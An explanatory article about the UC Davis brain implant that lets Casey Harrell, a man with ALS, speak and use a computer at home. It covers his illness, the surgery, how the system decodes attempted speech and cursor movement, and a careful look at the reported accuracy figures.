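# The UC Davis brain implant that lets a man with ALS speak and use a computer at home

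## The man, the implant and the claims

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into words or computer commands. In June 2026 a team led from the University of California, Davis, reported that Casey Harrell, a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), had used one at home to speak and to run his own computer, with no researcher present. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Harrell, a climate campaigner who was 47 when the report came out, can no longer walk, and few people can understand his unaided speech. Four small grids of electrodes sit in the part of his brain that directs the muscles used in speaking. When he tries to say a sentence, computers turn the activity there into text and read it aloud in a synthetic copy of his former voice.

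*Nature Medicine* published *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Card 2026) on 15 June 2026, according to *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, which helped to fund the work. "Intracortical" means the electrodes go into the cortex, the brain's outer layer, instead of resting on it. The first of the paper's eleven authors, Nicholas Card, is a postdoctoral researcher at UC Davis. The neurosurgeon David Brandman, who put in the implant, and the neuroscientist Sergey Stavisky led the study, with colleagues at Brown University and Mass General Brigham. Card (2026) presents the work as an extension of two earlier papers on the same man, one on turning his attempted speech into text and one on moving a cursor. The main advance was that Harrell and his caregivers could now run the system themselves,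 day after day. The trial's researchers call him T15 in their papers, but he has let them use his name.

### What ALS does to speech

Voluntary movement depends on two kinds of nerve cell. Upper motor neurons run from the motor cortex, the strip of brain that issues movement commands, to the brainstem and spinal cord. Lower motor neurons carry the commands from there to the muscles. In ALS, both kinds degenerate and die. They stop sending messages to the muscles, which weaken, twitch and waste away, according to NINDS's *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*. People with the disease lose the ability to walk, talk, chew and finally breathe.

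Speech needs fast, finely timed movements of the lips, tongue, jaw, larynx and chest, so damage to the relay affects it early. The result is dysarthria, speech that is hard to understand because the muscles producing it are weak or badly controlled. *To Treat or Not to Treat*, a review of speech therapy in ALS, lists its usual features as imprecise consonants, a nasal and harsh voice, and a slow rate. How early dysarthria appears depends a good deal on where the disease begins. *Rate of speech decline in individuals with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, a study of 166 patients, found that most of those whose symptoms began in the limbs or trunk still had functional speech after 60 months. When the disease began in the muscles of the mouth and throat, speaking rate fell below 120 words a minute, the study's threshold for speech loss, after about 23 months. Harrell's symptoms began in his legs,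 but his speech did not last as long as that pattern would suggest.

ALS usually does not affect intelligence or the ability to think, according to Vanderbilt Health's patient information, *Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis (ALS)*. The research team checked this in Harrell's case with a modified version of a standard screening test of mental function. He scored 27 out of 27 and kept that score for the eight months after surgery that the first paper covers.

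A speech implant can work because the command to speak begins upstream of much of the damage. When Harrell tries to say a word, cells in his motor cortex still fire in a pattern that reflects the movements he is attempting. *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, an essay by Harrell and Card, describes intentions that fail to reach the muscles but still produce distinctive activity in the cortex. Electrodes placed there can detect the command. Harrell has to try to move his mouth to use the system, rather than merely think about a sentence.

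This activity may not last, because ALS damages upper motor neurons, whose cell bodies are in the cortex, where the electrodes record. Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts*, published in August 2024, mentions a woman with ALS in the Netherlands whose implant, of a different type, worked for more than seven years before a loss of brain tissue left her unable to control it. Harrell was also not completely paralyzed when he joined the trial. He could move his eyes and neck, make limited facial movements, and produce sound.

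### Harrell before the implant

Harrell very probably learned he had ALS in May 2020, though accounts differ by a year. In the joint essay, Card gives the year as 2020, but Harrell writes that he heard about the trial in early May 2023, "just after the fourth anniversary of my diagnosis", which would mean spring 2019. He very probably meant the third anniversary, because older sources favor 2020. A Guardian profile written around the end of 2021 places the diagnosis two months into the pandemic. A GoFundMe appeal, *Support for Casey Harrell and his family*, written about six months after the diagnosis, dates it to May and gives his daughter's age as two. If the diagnosis had been in 2019, the appeal would date from the end of that year, but she was seven in the summer of 2026 and so could not have been two by then. The start of his symptoms is harder to date, since accounts imply dates from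 late 2017 to 2019.

He first noticed trouble running, then fatigue, which he blamed on a new baby and a demanding campaign. He then developed a limp and fell several times. One doctor suspected a harmless twitching condition, and a positive test for Lyme disease made the cause harder to identify. By spring 2020 his hands were weakening. Neurologists at the University of California, San Francisco, then diagnosed ALS, and he could expect to live two to five more years. Six months later he was using a walker.

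He lost his voice more gradually. Harrell recalls waking one day when his daughter was two and finding he could no longer sing to her. By the end of 2021 he was sometimes inaudible and had to condense his thoughts into short sentences. By mid-2023 almost nobody could understand him.

At that point he had two main ways of communicating. The team's first paper, *An Accurate and Rapidly Calibrating Speech Neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024), reports the speed of both. He could talk to someone who knew his speech well enough to interpret it, at an average of 6.8 correct words a minute, with wide variation. Or he could type at 6.3 correct words a minute with a head mouse, a motion sensor that moves a cursor as the wearer turns his head. Ordinary English conversation runs at about 160 words a minute. At either of Harrell's speeds, a twenty-word sentence takes about three minutes,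 and he writes that keeping up with a conversation "was out of the question".

Harrell had outlived most people with his diagnosis, which made him ineligible for most ALS trials, though not for this one. He says people often ask why he agreed to brain surgery. He answers that ALS changes how he weighs risk, because he expected to lose his livelihood and be cut off from society if he lost his voice completely. He also spent some time checking up on the team before he agreed.

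### The trial and the surgery

He joined the BrainGate2 trial. Stanford Health Care's *BrainGate2* gives its official title as "Feasibility Study of an Intracortical Neural Interface System for Persons With Tetraplegia". Tetraplegia is weakness or paralysis in all four limbs. The trial aims to gather preliminary safety information and to show that people with tetraplegia can control a cursor and other devices with their thoughts, which is more modest than showing that a treatment works better than the alternatives. Tundra Space's *BrainGate2*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives a start date of May 2009 and a planned enrollment of 27 people. According to BrainGate's *Clinical Trials*, six US sites are recruiting, including UC Davis, and volunteers are asked to live within three hours' drive of a site and commit to 13 months. Harrell has stayed much longer. The device remains investigational,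 so US law allows its use only in research.

For most of its history, BrainGate research dealt with attempted movements of the arm and hand, and it took up speech later. By the time of the 2024 paper, 19 people had taken part in BrainGate2 and its predecessor. Harrell was the second of them whose speech implant had produced published results. The first, a woman, had two arrays in the region where he has four.

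The operation took place in July 2023 and lasted five hours from first incision to closure. With Harrell under general anesthesia, the surgeons opened a window five centimeters square in the left side of his skull and inserted four microelectrode arrays made by Blackrock Neurotech. Each array is 3.2 millimeters square and carries 64 electrodes in an eight-by-eight grid, for a total of 256 across the four arrays. A pneumatic tool drove the electrodes 1.5 millimeters into the cortex, where each one can detect the firing of a single neuron or a few neighboring neurons. Harrell went home on the third day after surgery.

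All four arrays are in the left precentral gyrus, a ridge of cortex that coordinates movement, including the movements of speech. The left side was not a foregone conclusion, because Harrell is left-handed, and some left-handed people have their main language areas on the right. Brain scans taken while he did language tasks settled the matter. The team then matched a detailed map of cortical areas to his own brain and used it to choose the four sites:

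- Two arrays went into area 6v, part of the premotor cortex, one in its upper portion and one in its lower. Arrays in 6v had already given useful speech signals in the earlier participant.
- One went into area 4, the primary motor cortex. In humans this area often lies inside a fold, largely out of reach of such arrays.
- One went into area 55b, a language-related area a little higher up. As far as the team knew, nobody had recorded from either area 4 or area 55b with arrays of this kind before.

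Each pair of arrays in Harrell's brain connects to a pedestal, a socket that is fixed to the skull with titanium screws and sticks out through the skin. Cables carry the signals from the two pedestals to computers on a wheeled cart, so someone has to connect him every day. In the essay, he describes his wife starting the computers, cleaning the skin around the pedestals, replacing their protective caps with the recording connectors and attaching the cables.

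### From surgery to publication

At first the terms of the trial did not allow his wife to do this alone. The investigational device exemption, the US permission needed to test an unapproved device in people, required a researcher to be there whenever Harrell used the system. In practice, he used it two to four days a week. On day 281 after the surgery, a change to the exemption let his care partners, the family members and assistants trained to connect the equipment, start it without a researcher. The timeline of system changes in the supplementary information to *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026) lists the switch to this "independent mode" on the same day.

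The team dates the surgery only to the month, so most of the calendar dates below are estimates worked out from the day counts.

| Post-implant day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | July 2023 | Surgery |
| 25 | August 2023 | First recordings and first decoded speech |
| 244 | March 2024 | Last data in the first speech paper |
| 281 | April or early May 2024 | Care partners can start the system without a researcher |
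| 358 | Around July 2024 | Cursor control of Harrell's own computer added to the home system |
| | August 2024 | *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes the first speech paper |
| 678 | May or early June 2025 | Last data in the main analysis of the new paper |
| | 15 June 2026 | *Nature Medicine* publishes the new paper |

On the first day of use, the words Harrell was trying to say appeared on the screen, and he cried. The researchers paused their evaluation so he and his family could celebrate.

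The period from that day to day 678 lasted 653 days, or a little over 21 months. Harrell could use the system without a researcher for 397 of those days, about 13 months. He kept using the implant after the period covered by the data, and had lived with it for almost three years when he wrote the essay.

### The headline claims

The claims reached the public mainly through the university's announcement, UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS*, and a press release for the journal, Nature Asia's *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026). News outlets shortened them, as in The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, whose headline added that he could "work full time, no researchers needed". All of these claims concern one man, but they rest on several kinds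 of evidence.

- The 99% accuracy comes from prompted tests. Harrell tried to say sentences shown on a screen, so the researchers knew the intended words and could count the errors.
- The speed of 56 words a minute is an average from the system's logs of personal use, meaning Harrell's use of it for his own purposes. Here nobody has an independent record of what he meant to say. A companion figure, that 92% of sentences were at least mostly correct, depends on ratings he gave himself.
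- The total of more than 3,800 hours also comes from usage logs, which count the time the system was running in personal use.
- The "nearly two years" rests on the dates of those logs. For the related claim that the implant kept working over that time, the team also has the brain recordings themselves, which let it compare the signals from one month with those from another.
- Full-time work is a matter of testimony. Card's paper describes Harrell as "maintaining full-time employment", and Brandman told a reporter that he had gone back to work full time.

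## How the system turns brain signals into words, a voice and cursor movements

Harrell's system has separate decoders for speech, cursor movement and clicks, all using the same brain recordings. For speech, a neural network first estimates which phonemes, the basic sounds of spoken English, he is trying to make. Language models then identify the most probable sentence from those sounds, and a synthetic voice reads it aloud. Of the four networked computers on the cart, one records the brain signals, one measures the activity, one runs the phoneme decoder and the screen, and one runs the language models.

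To ask a question such as "Did you pay the bill?", Harrell can just start trying to talk. The phoneme decoder runs continuously, and the system starts a new sentence as soon as any phoneme becomes more probable than silence. Card and colleagues tested this rule on recordings of 2,004 prompted sentences. It detected speech every time Harrell was talking, and falsely detected it in fewer than 1% of the periods when he was waiting or listening. Card reports that the decoder also sometimes detected speech while Harrell dozed, and printed nonsense.

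### From voltages to spike counts

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. The equipment on Harrell's two pedestals measures the voltage at each of the 256 electrodes 30,000 times a second. When he speaks silently, at about 50 words a minute, the five-word question takes about six seconds and produces some 46 million readings. A filter keeps only the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 cycles a second, where spikes stand out best. The software then estimates the noise shared by the 64 electrodes in each array and subtracts it.

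From the remaining signal, the system takes two measures at each electrode. The first is a count of spikes, which are moments when the voltage falls below −4.5 times the electrode's root mean square voltage, a measure of the signal's usual size. If that size were 10 microvolts, the threshold would be −45 microvolts. The second is spike band power, the average of the squared voltages, which also reflects pulses too small to cross the threshold. Neither measure separates one neuron from its neighbors, but Card and colleagues cite earlier research in which decoders worked about as well without that separation.

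The system totals the counts and averages the power over every 20 milliseconds, producing a list of 512 numbers each time. The whole question becomes 300 such lists. The software rescales each number by its average and spread over the previous 20 sentences. It then smooths the series by averaging each moment with those just before and after it, giving the nearest ones the most weight. Because smoothing uses data from after each moment, the output runs 160 milliseconds behind.

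The decoder takes no input from a microphone, and it works even when Harrell makes no sound. But he can still make sounds, and vibrations from his voice could shake the recording equipment, so that the decoder would in effect be using sound. To check, Card and colleagues had him say single words at four volumes, from silent to loud, and compared the microphone signal with the electrode voltages. The two were significantly correlated in 38 of 623 trials, or about 6%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. He spoke silently in nine of those 38 trials.

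### From spikes to phonemes

Every 80 milliseconds, the phoneme decoder uses recent brain activity to assign probabilities to 41 labels: 39 English phonemes, silence, and a "blank" that means no new sound. The six-second question gives 75 steps but contains only 12 phonemes, so most steps repeat a sound or come out blank. Merging the repeats and then deleting the blanks leaves the phoneme sequence. If the most probable labels at successive steps are B, B, blank, I, I, L, the result is B, I, L, the sounds of "bill".

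Card and colleagues found that the decoder's mistakes at this stage were mostly between sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, such as P and B or T and D. A speaker closes and releases the lips to say either P or B, and the main difference is whether the vocal cords vibrate. One would expect such confusions because the electrodes pick up attempted movements.

### From phonemes to a sentence

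A language model scores how likely a sequence of words is. The first one in Harrell's system is a 5-gram model, which estimates the probability of a word from up to four words before it. The team trained it on a large collection of web text. Its vocabulary has 125,000 words, while a native speaker typically knows 20,000 to 40,000. The vocabulary comes from a pronouncing dictionary, which lists each word's phonemes, and the team added names that Harrell supplied, including those of relatives and researchers.

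As phoneme probabilities arrive, the software uses a beam search to build many partial sentences at once. At each step it extends them with sounds that fit words in the dictionary, scores the results and discards the weakest. The best candidate so far appears on the screen while Harrell is still speaking, and it can change as more sounds come in.

Suppose he reaches the last word of his question and the decoder cannot identify which of three lip sounds he is making. The probabilities below are invented.

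| First sound | Probability from the phoneme decoder | Word | Probability of the word after "did you pay the" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | pill | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| B | 0.40 | bill | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| M | 0.10 | mill | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

From the brain signal alone, the system would choose "pill", but adding the language model makes "bill" 160 times as probable as "pill", so the system correctly prints "bill".

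The real calculation adds logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying, and weights the two sources differently. After testing many settings, Card and colleagues multiplied the logarithms of the phoneme probabilities by 0.3. For a single step, that shrinks P's 25% lead over B to about 7%. The brain signal still strongly affects the result because its evidence builds up over many steps.

When the sentence ends, the system scores it again with a larger version of the 5-gram model and keeps the 100 most likely word sequences. A large language model then rescores those. Peracha, Iacobacci and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized and Adaptable User Interface*, identify it as OPT 6.7b, an openly available model with 6.7 billion parameters, and say that the whole chain runs locally. OPT helps because it can use the entire sentence. In "The bill came and I need you to pay it," for example, "bill"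 and "pay" are too far apart for a 5-gram model to connect, but OPT can connect them. In the settings from the 2024 paper, the two models' scores carry equal weight. Since day 361, the system has also given the language model Harrell's recent sentences, so an earlier mention of a pharmacy could raise the score of "pill" relative to "bill".

Only the language models can resolve some ambiguities. "There" and "they're" have the same phonemes, so even a perfect phoneme decoder could not tell them apart. Feghhi, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LightBeam* that a program that settles on the more common "there" too early can never produce "They're happy." It has to keep both spellings as candidates until later words show which one fits.

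The language models correct many of the decoder's errors. At the start of seven test sessions in the first paper, when the decoder had not yet fully adjusted to that day's brain signals, about 10% of the phonemes were wrong before the language models were applied. If those errors fell at random, roughly a third of four-phoneme words would contain at least one, but only about 5% of the words in the final sentences were wrong.

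### Why the mistakes sound fluent

The same process can turn a correctly decoded sound into a wrong word. Suppose Harrell wants to ask, "Did you find the pill?" and the decoder gives the same three probabilities as before, so its first choice is now right. If "bill" is three times as likely as "pill" after "did you find the", the product for "bill" is 2.4 times as large as the product for "pill", and the system prints "Did you find the bill?" instead.

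Every word on the screen comes from the system's dictionary, and every finished sentence has scored well as English, so errors can be harder to notice than typing mistakes. Harrell rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" as "mostly correct". At least one word in it is wrong, but a listener could not tell which. If a word is missing from the vocabulary, the system also produces something else in its place, unless Harrell uses a separate mode to spell it letter by letter.

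The language models have the least context when Harrell says very little. He told the team that the decoder had more trouble with sentences of about three words or fewer, according to the supplementary information to Card. He also said that in some sentences the decoder miscounts the phonemes and gets everything after that wrong.

The language-model stages are one reason the system needs large computers. Feghhi and colleagues measured their memory use at about 320 gigabytes, roughly twenty times what an ordinary laptop has. Their program runs a more compact large language model every 1.25 seconds during the search, so it can use a much smaller n-gram model. On recordings the UC Davis team had released from Harrell's sessions, it needed about 12 gigabytes and made slightly fewer errors than the original. The test used stored data, but it suggests that memory requirements need not keep such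 a system on a cart.

### The voice

A small punctuation program adds commas and full stops to the chosen sentence. A text-to-speech model then reads it aloud, pausing at the punctuation.

To make that model sound like Harrell, the team collected home videos and other recordings from before ALS affected his speech. They cut the clear passages into sentences, reduced the noise, transcribed them and checked that they contained enough examples of every phoneme. They then used the clips to adjust a model already trained on another person's speech. Harrell and his family thought the result sounded closer to his old voice than a commercial version he had bought earlier. In the 55th session the team replaced it with a newer model that sounded less robotic. Harrell was moved the first time he used the new one, and repeatedly told everyone, with an expletive, that he was back.

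The system originally read each sentence aloud as soon as it was ready. Later, Harrell could choose whether and when to play a sentence by looking at an on-screen button while an eye tracker followed his gaze. This let him time his remarks, or repeat one to get attention or a laugh. He can also send the text to his own computer as if he had typed it. Because the voice is generated from text, it cannot reproduce the pitch or emphasis he intended. Direct brain-to-voice decoding aims to reproduce both.

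### How long it takes

As Harrell speaks, the words appear with a delay of 160 to 240 milliseconds. Smoothing accounts for 160 milliseconds, and the wait for the next step can add another 80. The phoneme decoder and the language model typically take less than a millisecond each.

The longer wait comes at the end. Harrell can select a "done" button, or he can stop speaking and let the system close the sentence after six seconds of silence. The computers then rescale and smooth the whole recording again with updated averages, run it back through the phoneme decoder, and carry out the final language-model stages. Card measured this step in more than 72,000 sentences from personal use:

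| Median time to finalize | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences | 2.7 seconds | 1.8 seconds |
| Under 20 words | 2.1 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 20 words or more | 6.3 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

The transformer, the newer of the two phoneme decoders, reprocesses a sentence in 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.77 for the recurrent network. The language-model stages also became faster, although the models had not changed. Card attributes their speedup to more accurate phoneme probabilities, which leave fewer candidates to search.

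At these speeds, "Did you pay the bill?" would be ready about a second after Harrell selected "done". If he let the sentence time out, the wait would be more than seven seconds. Neither figure includes any time he spends correcting the text or choosing to play it.

### How the phoneme decoders learned

Training requires recordings in which the team knows what Harrell was trying to say. The first of these came from the Copy Task, in which he tries to say sentences shown on a screen. Software converts each sentence into phonemes, so the team knows which sounds he attempted and in what order, but not when he attempted each one. With most speakers, a sound recording would show the timing, but Harrell's speech is very unclear, and silent speech leaves no sound to record.

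Both phoneme decoders deal with this through connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that considers every possible timing. Take the word "be", which has two phonemes, and spread it over three steps. Five sequences reduce to B, EE once repeats merge and blanks drop out:

- B, B, EE
- B, EE, EE
- blank, B, EE
- B, blank, EE
- B, EE, blank

For each sequence, the software multiplies the three probabilities that the network gave those labels, then adds the five products to get the total probability of B, EE. Training adjusts the network to make this total as large as possible, usually by minimizing its negative logarithm. Because the total includes all five sequences, nobody has to mark where the B ended.

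The first decoder was a recurrent network. At each step, it combined the latest 280 milliseconds of data with a running summary of earlier activity. Around day 600, the team replaced it with a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer uses attention, which computes a weighted mix of information from other steps for each step, with weights that depend on what those steps contain. Harrell's has 12 attention blocks in a row. It is causal, meaning each step can use only itself and earlier steps, so it can produce words before he has finished the sentence.

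Both networks also have to correct for changes in the signals from one day to the next. For example, an electrode might pick up a neuron more strongly on Tuesday than on Monday, even if Harrell says the same thing. The recurrent network therefore passed each day's data through a transformation learned for that day, before the layers that all days shared. The transformer makes a simpler correction by adding a fixed list of numbers, or offset, learned for each day. The team found that this worked better with the new design.

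The table compares the two, with details of the recurrent network from Card and colleagues and details of the transformer from Card. A batch is the group of sentences the network processes before each adjustment of its weights.

| | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Main structure | 5 layers of 512 units | 12 causal attention blocks |
| Correction for the day | Learned transformation | Learned offset |
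| Sentences in a batch | Up to 64, all from one day | 96, from six random days |
| Length of training | 2,000 to 50,000 batches | 400,000 to 600,000 batches |

On the first day of training, Harrell attempted 213 prompted sentences in half an hour, enough to start with a 50-word vocabulary. On the second day, he attempted 260 more over 1.4 hours before the team switched to the full vocabulary. In the eight months that the first paper covers, he attempted 10,481 prompted sentences, which gave 67 hours of recordings. The transformer had much more training data, drawn from all the usable prompted sentences up to then and sentences from personal use that Harrell had confirmed as correct. The team held back a tenth of each day's data to check progress. Training took 24 to 36 hours on a single high-end consumer graphics card. For both networks, the team added random noise and artificial shifts to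 the recordings so that the decoder would tolerate similar changes in real use.

Card reports no drop in performance after the switch, even though Harrell had no practice period. One likely reason is that speaking, unlike steering a cursor, does not require constant correction based on what the screen shows. The team did not alternate between the two decoders in daily use, so the logs alone cannot isolate the effect of the new design. A transformer also did better in an independent comparison by Feghhi and colleagues, who trained their own on Harrell's released recordings. It got about 4.8% of words wrong, compared with 6.7% for the recurrent network with the same language models. *Time-Masked Transformers with Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for Neural Speech Decoding* (2025) reports that several entries in an earlier competition, which used another person's recordings, had also replaced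 the recurrent network with transformers.

### Learning from confirmed sentences

A decoder trained once gradually loses accuracy as the signals change. In tests on stored recordings, Card and colleagues found that a decoder could work for at least 20 days without new training data, and for months if it kept learning. Harrell can recalibrate the speech decoder by trying to say prompted sentences; 20 sentences take about seven and a half minutes. He now chooses how many to do at the start of a day, from none to 20.

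Most of the updating happens in the background. After each sentence, Harrell can rate its accuracy. If he confirms that it is correct, the system has a recording paired with the right words, just as it would from the Copy Task. The software uses this pair to adjust the network while he continues talking.

The 2024 paper describes how the software recalibrated the recurrent network. Each day began with a copy of the previous day's input layer, and updates started after a handful of sentences. The software mixed 60% new data with 40% from earlier days so that the network would not adapt too closely to one day and lose what it had learned before. On 29 days when Harrell used the system only for his own purposes, he asked for a prompted recalibration three times.

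Background learning depends on accurate ratings. Confirming a wrong sentence would train the decoder on the mistake, so the team asked Harrell to accept only exact matches. Even "cat" in place of "cats" counted as wrong. The method is also biased, because a wrong sentence that stays uncorrected can't be used as a confirmed example. The decoder therefore probably gets the least training on the words it most often gets wrong.

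According to the timeline in Card, accuracy in personal use rose immediately after the team fixed a major bug in the background calibration on day 412. The jump suggests that background calibration matters a good deal in daily use, though nobody compared the faulty and repaired versions side by side. Some of the earlier usage records were therefore collected while the calibration was not working properly.

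### Moving the cursor and clicking

To move the cursor, Harrell at first imagined moving a computer mouse with his right hand. Although surgeons had placed his electrodes for speech, Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* that the same area also carries usable signals about hand movement. Over time, Harrell stopped thinking about his hand and relied on what he calls intuition.

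The cursor decoder uses the same two measures from each electrode, but updates every 10 milliseconds. In its original, linear form, it followed this equation:

*v*ₜ = *α* *v*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *α*) *β* *D* *f*ₜ

Here *f*ₜ is the current list of 512 numbers, and *v*ₜ is the cursor's velocity, with one number for left-right movement and one for up-down. *D* is a table of weights that turns the 512 numbers into those two. *β* sets the speed, and *α* sets how much of the previous velocity carries over. The team used values of *α* around 0.9. At 0.9, about 35% of the old velocity remains after a tenth of a second, so the cursor moves smoothly but is slow to change direction.

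A further step makes slow cursor movements slower and fast ones faster, which helps the user hit tiny buttons and cross long distances. The formula is *s* = *r*(|*v*|/*r*)ᵖ, where |*v*| is the decoded speed, *s* is the final speed, *r* is the speed this step leaves unchanged, and *p* sets the strength of the effect. With *p* at 1.5, as in the last test session, a movement at a quarter of *r* slows to half its speed, and one at four times *r* doubles in speed.

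Harrell calibrates the weights in *D* by playing a game, steering the cursor to targets. The software assumes that he is always trying to move straight toward the current target, and every two or three seconds it recalculates the weights to best fit that assumption. At first the computer moves the cursor for him, then it gradually hands over control as the decoder's estimates improve. The first time he tried it, he had full control after 34 seconds and reached a target six seconds later.

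A separate decoder, a linear classifier, estimates the probability that Harrell is trying to click. At first he imagined squeezing his right fist, but later he stopped thinking about the hand here too. To prevent accidental clicks, the decoder by default acts only when at least 80% of its estimates over 70 milliseconds indicate a click, and then it waits a second before it can click again. Harrell can change the sensitivity and usually sets it somewhat higher than the default.

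Until day 612, Harrell had to calibrate the cursor and click decoders together, but since then he has been able to calibrate either alone. On day 621, the team changed the game by replacing targets at fixed distances around a center with smaller ones that can appear anywhere. Unlike the speech decoder, the cursor decoder does not learn in the background, so Harrell starts a calibration when he notices control getting worse. This may be because the software can learn what he meant from a confirmed sentence but not from ordinary cursor use.

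Harrell's cursor control depends mainly on one of the four arrays. Singer-Clark and colleagues measured the angle between the decoded direction and the direction of the target, where guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. The error was 39 degrees with all four arrays and 40 degrees with only the array in the upper part of area 6v. The array in area 55b alone was barely better than chance. All four arrays carry information about clicks. For speech, the order is almost reversed, with area 55b among the most useful sites and the upper 6v array contributing least. Nobody knows whether surgeons could find an equally useful spot for cursor control in other people.

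Speaking also disturbs the cursor. When Harrell had to say a word while moving the cursor, the median time to reach and hold a target rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds. In a later analysis, leaving out the electrodes that responded to speech did not solve the problem.

On day 654 the team replaced the linear cursor decoder with a recurrent network, which needed less calibration and performed as well or better, according to Card. The click decoder stayed linear. The main analysis ends on day 678, so nearly all the cursor use it covers relied on the linear cursor decoder.

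## Tests with prompted sentences and cursor targets

The researchers measure the system's accuracy with tasks whose correct answers are known in advance, so they can count every mistake. The man tries to say sentences shown on a screen in the speech tests and to move the cursor to target squares in a grid in the cursor tests.

### Counting wrong words

Each trial of the Copy Task starts with a written sentence and a red square on Harrell's monitor. When the square turns green, he tries to say the sentence, and the decoded words appear as he speaks. He then looks at a "done" button, and the synthetic voice reads the decoded words aloud. Card and colleagues also had him end some trials by trying to squeeze his right hand, since a future user might not be able to control their eyes. A typical block of 50 sentences takes 15 to 25 minutes.

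The team scores the output by its word error rate. This is the smallest number of changes that would turn the decoded sentence into the intended one, divided by the number of words in the intended sentence:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

*S* is the number of words the system replaced, *D* is the number it left out, *I* is the number it added, and *N* is the number of words in the intended sentence. Word accuracy is 100% minus the word error rate.

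Suppose the screen shows "I need to call the pharmacy before they close today" and the system prints "I need to call pharmacy before they closed it today". It has left out "the", replaced "close" with "closed" and added "it". Three errors in a ten-word sentence give a word error rate of 30%, although anyone could still follow the sentence. The measure treats all words alike, so if the only error were "after" in place of "before", the rate would be just 10%, even though Harrell would have said the opposite of what he meant.

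The team calculates a session's error rate by dividing the total number of errors in all the test sentences by the total number of words. Averaging the sentences' error rates would give short sentences too much weight. If the system got one word wrong in a two-word sentence and none wrong in an 18-word sentence, the average would be 25%, even though only 5% of the words were wrong.

Card and colleagues chose their measures before they collected any data. They also decided in advance which blocks would count as tests and which would only supply training data, so they could not pick the best blocks afterwards.

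The prompted sentences are not quite a perfect answer key, because Harrell may not always attempt exactly the words on the screen. Card and colleagues cite research in which able-bodied people reading a paragraph aloud got 1% to 2% of the words wrong. If Harrell misreads a word and the decoder correctly identifies what he tried to say, the test still counts it as a decoder error. This hardly matters when the error rate is 10%, but when it is below 1%, his own mistakes could account for a good share of the errors.

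### The first study

The 2024 study covered 84 sessions in Harrell's home over 32 weeks. While the system had its initial 50-word vocabulary, the test sentences used only those words. The table gives the results from Card and colleagues. They estimated the confidence intervals by recalculating the error rate 10,000 times, each time using a random sample of the test sentences that allowed repeats.

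| Test | Vocabulary | Word error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 50 words | 0.44% | 0.0% to 1.4% |
| Second day | 50 words | 0% | |
| Second day | 125,000 words | 9.8% | 4.1% to 16.0% |
| Session 15 | 125,000 words | 2.5% | 1.0% to 4.5% |
| Last five test sessions | 125,000 words | 2.5% | 2.0% to 3.1% |

The system was more than 99% accurate on its first day, after half an hour of training. When there are so few words to choose from, a rough match to the brain signal is often enough. The larger vocabulary had 2,500 times as many words, and errors rose to nearly one word in ten.

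More recordings lowered the error rate. It fell below 5% after seven sessions, when the team had 6.6 hours of training data, and reached 2.7% within 16 hours of use, according to the preprint by Card and colleagues. Two earlier speech implants in other people had needed about 17 hours of training data and still got roughly a quarter of the words wrong. Harrell's error rate leveled off after that early drop. It was 2.5% in session 15 and averaged 2.5% over the last five test sessions, with daily results ranging from 1.0% to 3.3%. He spoke at 31.6 words a minute in those five sessions, about five times his speed with the head mouse.

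The Copy Task also gave the decoder an advantage it lacks in daily life. From session 12, background calibration could learn from every prompted sentence, not just those Harrell confirmed.

In their results, Card and colleagues report the 97.5% accuracy for the Copy Task, although the journal abstract gives it for "self-paced conversations". The word error rate for conversation was 3.7% (confidence interval 3.3% to 4.3%). That rate comes from 925 sentences whose intended wording the team worked out by asking Harrell or by studying the context and the decoder's phoneme probabilities. They could not do this for another 264 sentences from the same sessions, and badly garbled sentences would be the hardest to reconstruct. In one session, however, they checked all 43 of his sentences (873 words) with him and found an error rate of 2.5%.

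### The 99.2% result

In the new study, word accuracy in the Copy Task reached 99.2% with a vocabulary of the same size. According to the *Peer Review File*, which contains the referees' comments and the team's replies, the team ran benchmark sessions periodically throughout the study, but only the last three used the transformer, the phoneme decoder introduced around day 600. The earlier sessions all used the recurrent network. The main analysis ends on day 678, so the 99.2% describes roughly the last eleven weeks, and the claim of nearly two years' use is based mostly on the older decoder.

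An error rate of 0.8% means one wrong word in 125, compared with one in 40 in 2024. If errors occurred at random, about 92% of ten-word sentences would have none, up from about 78%. Harrell spoke only slightly more slowly in the newer tests, at 30.6 words a minute compared with 31.6 in the older ones.

The transformer also had more training data, so it is unclear from the benchmarks how much of the improvement came from its design. More data probably does not explain all of it, because the recurrent network's error rate had stayed at about 2.5% between sessions 15 and 84 even as recordings accumulated.

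The *Peer Review File* does not give the number of test sentences behind the 99.2%. Nor does it put figures on the confidence intervals, which appear only as vertical lines on a graph. The 2024 study offers a rough guide, because each of its test sessions included between 50 and 250 test sentences. Assume that the sentences averaged ten words and that the errors were independent:

- With 50 sentences, an error rate of 0.8% would mean just four wrong words. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 2%.
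- With 250 sentences, there would be 20 wrong words, and the interval would narrow to about 0.5% to 1.2%.

Errors may well cluster in a few bad sentences, which would make both ranges wider. Even so, the first range only just reaches the bottom of the 2024 interval, so the improvement is probably real. The decimal place is less reliable. With 50 sentences, two more wrong words would have lowered the score to 98.8%, and headline writers would have had to round up to report 99%.

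### Speaking aloud and speaking silently

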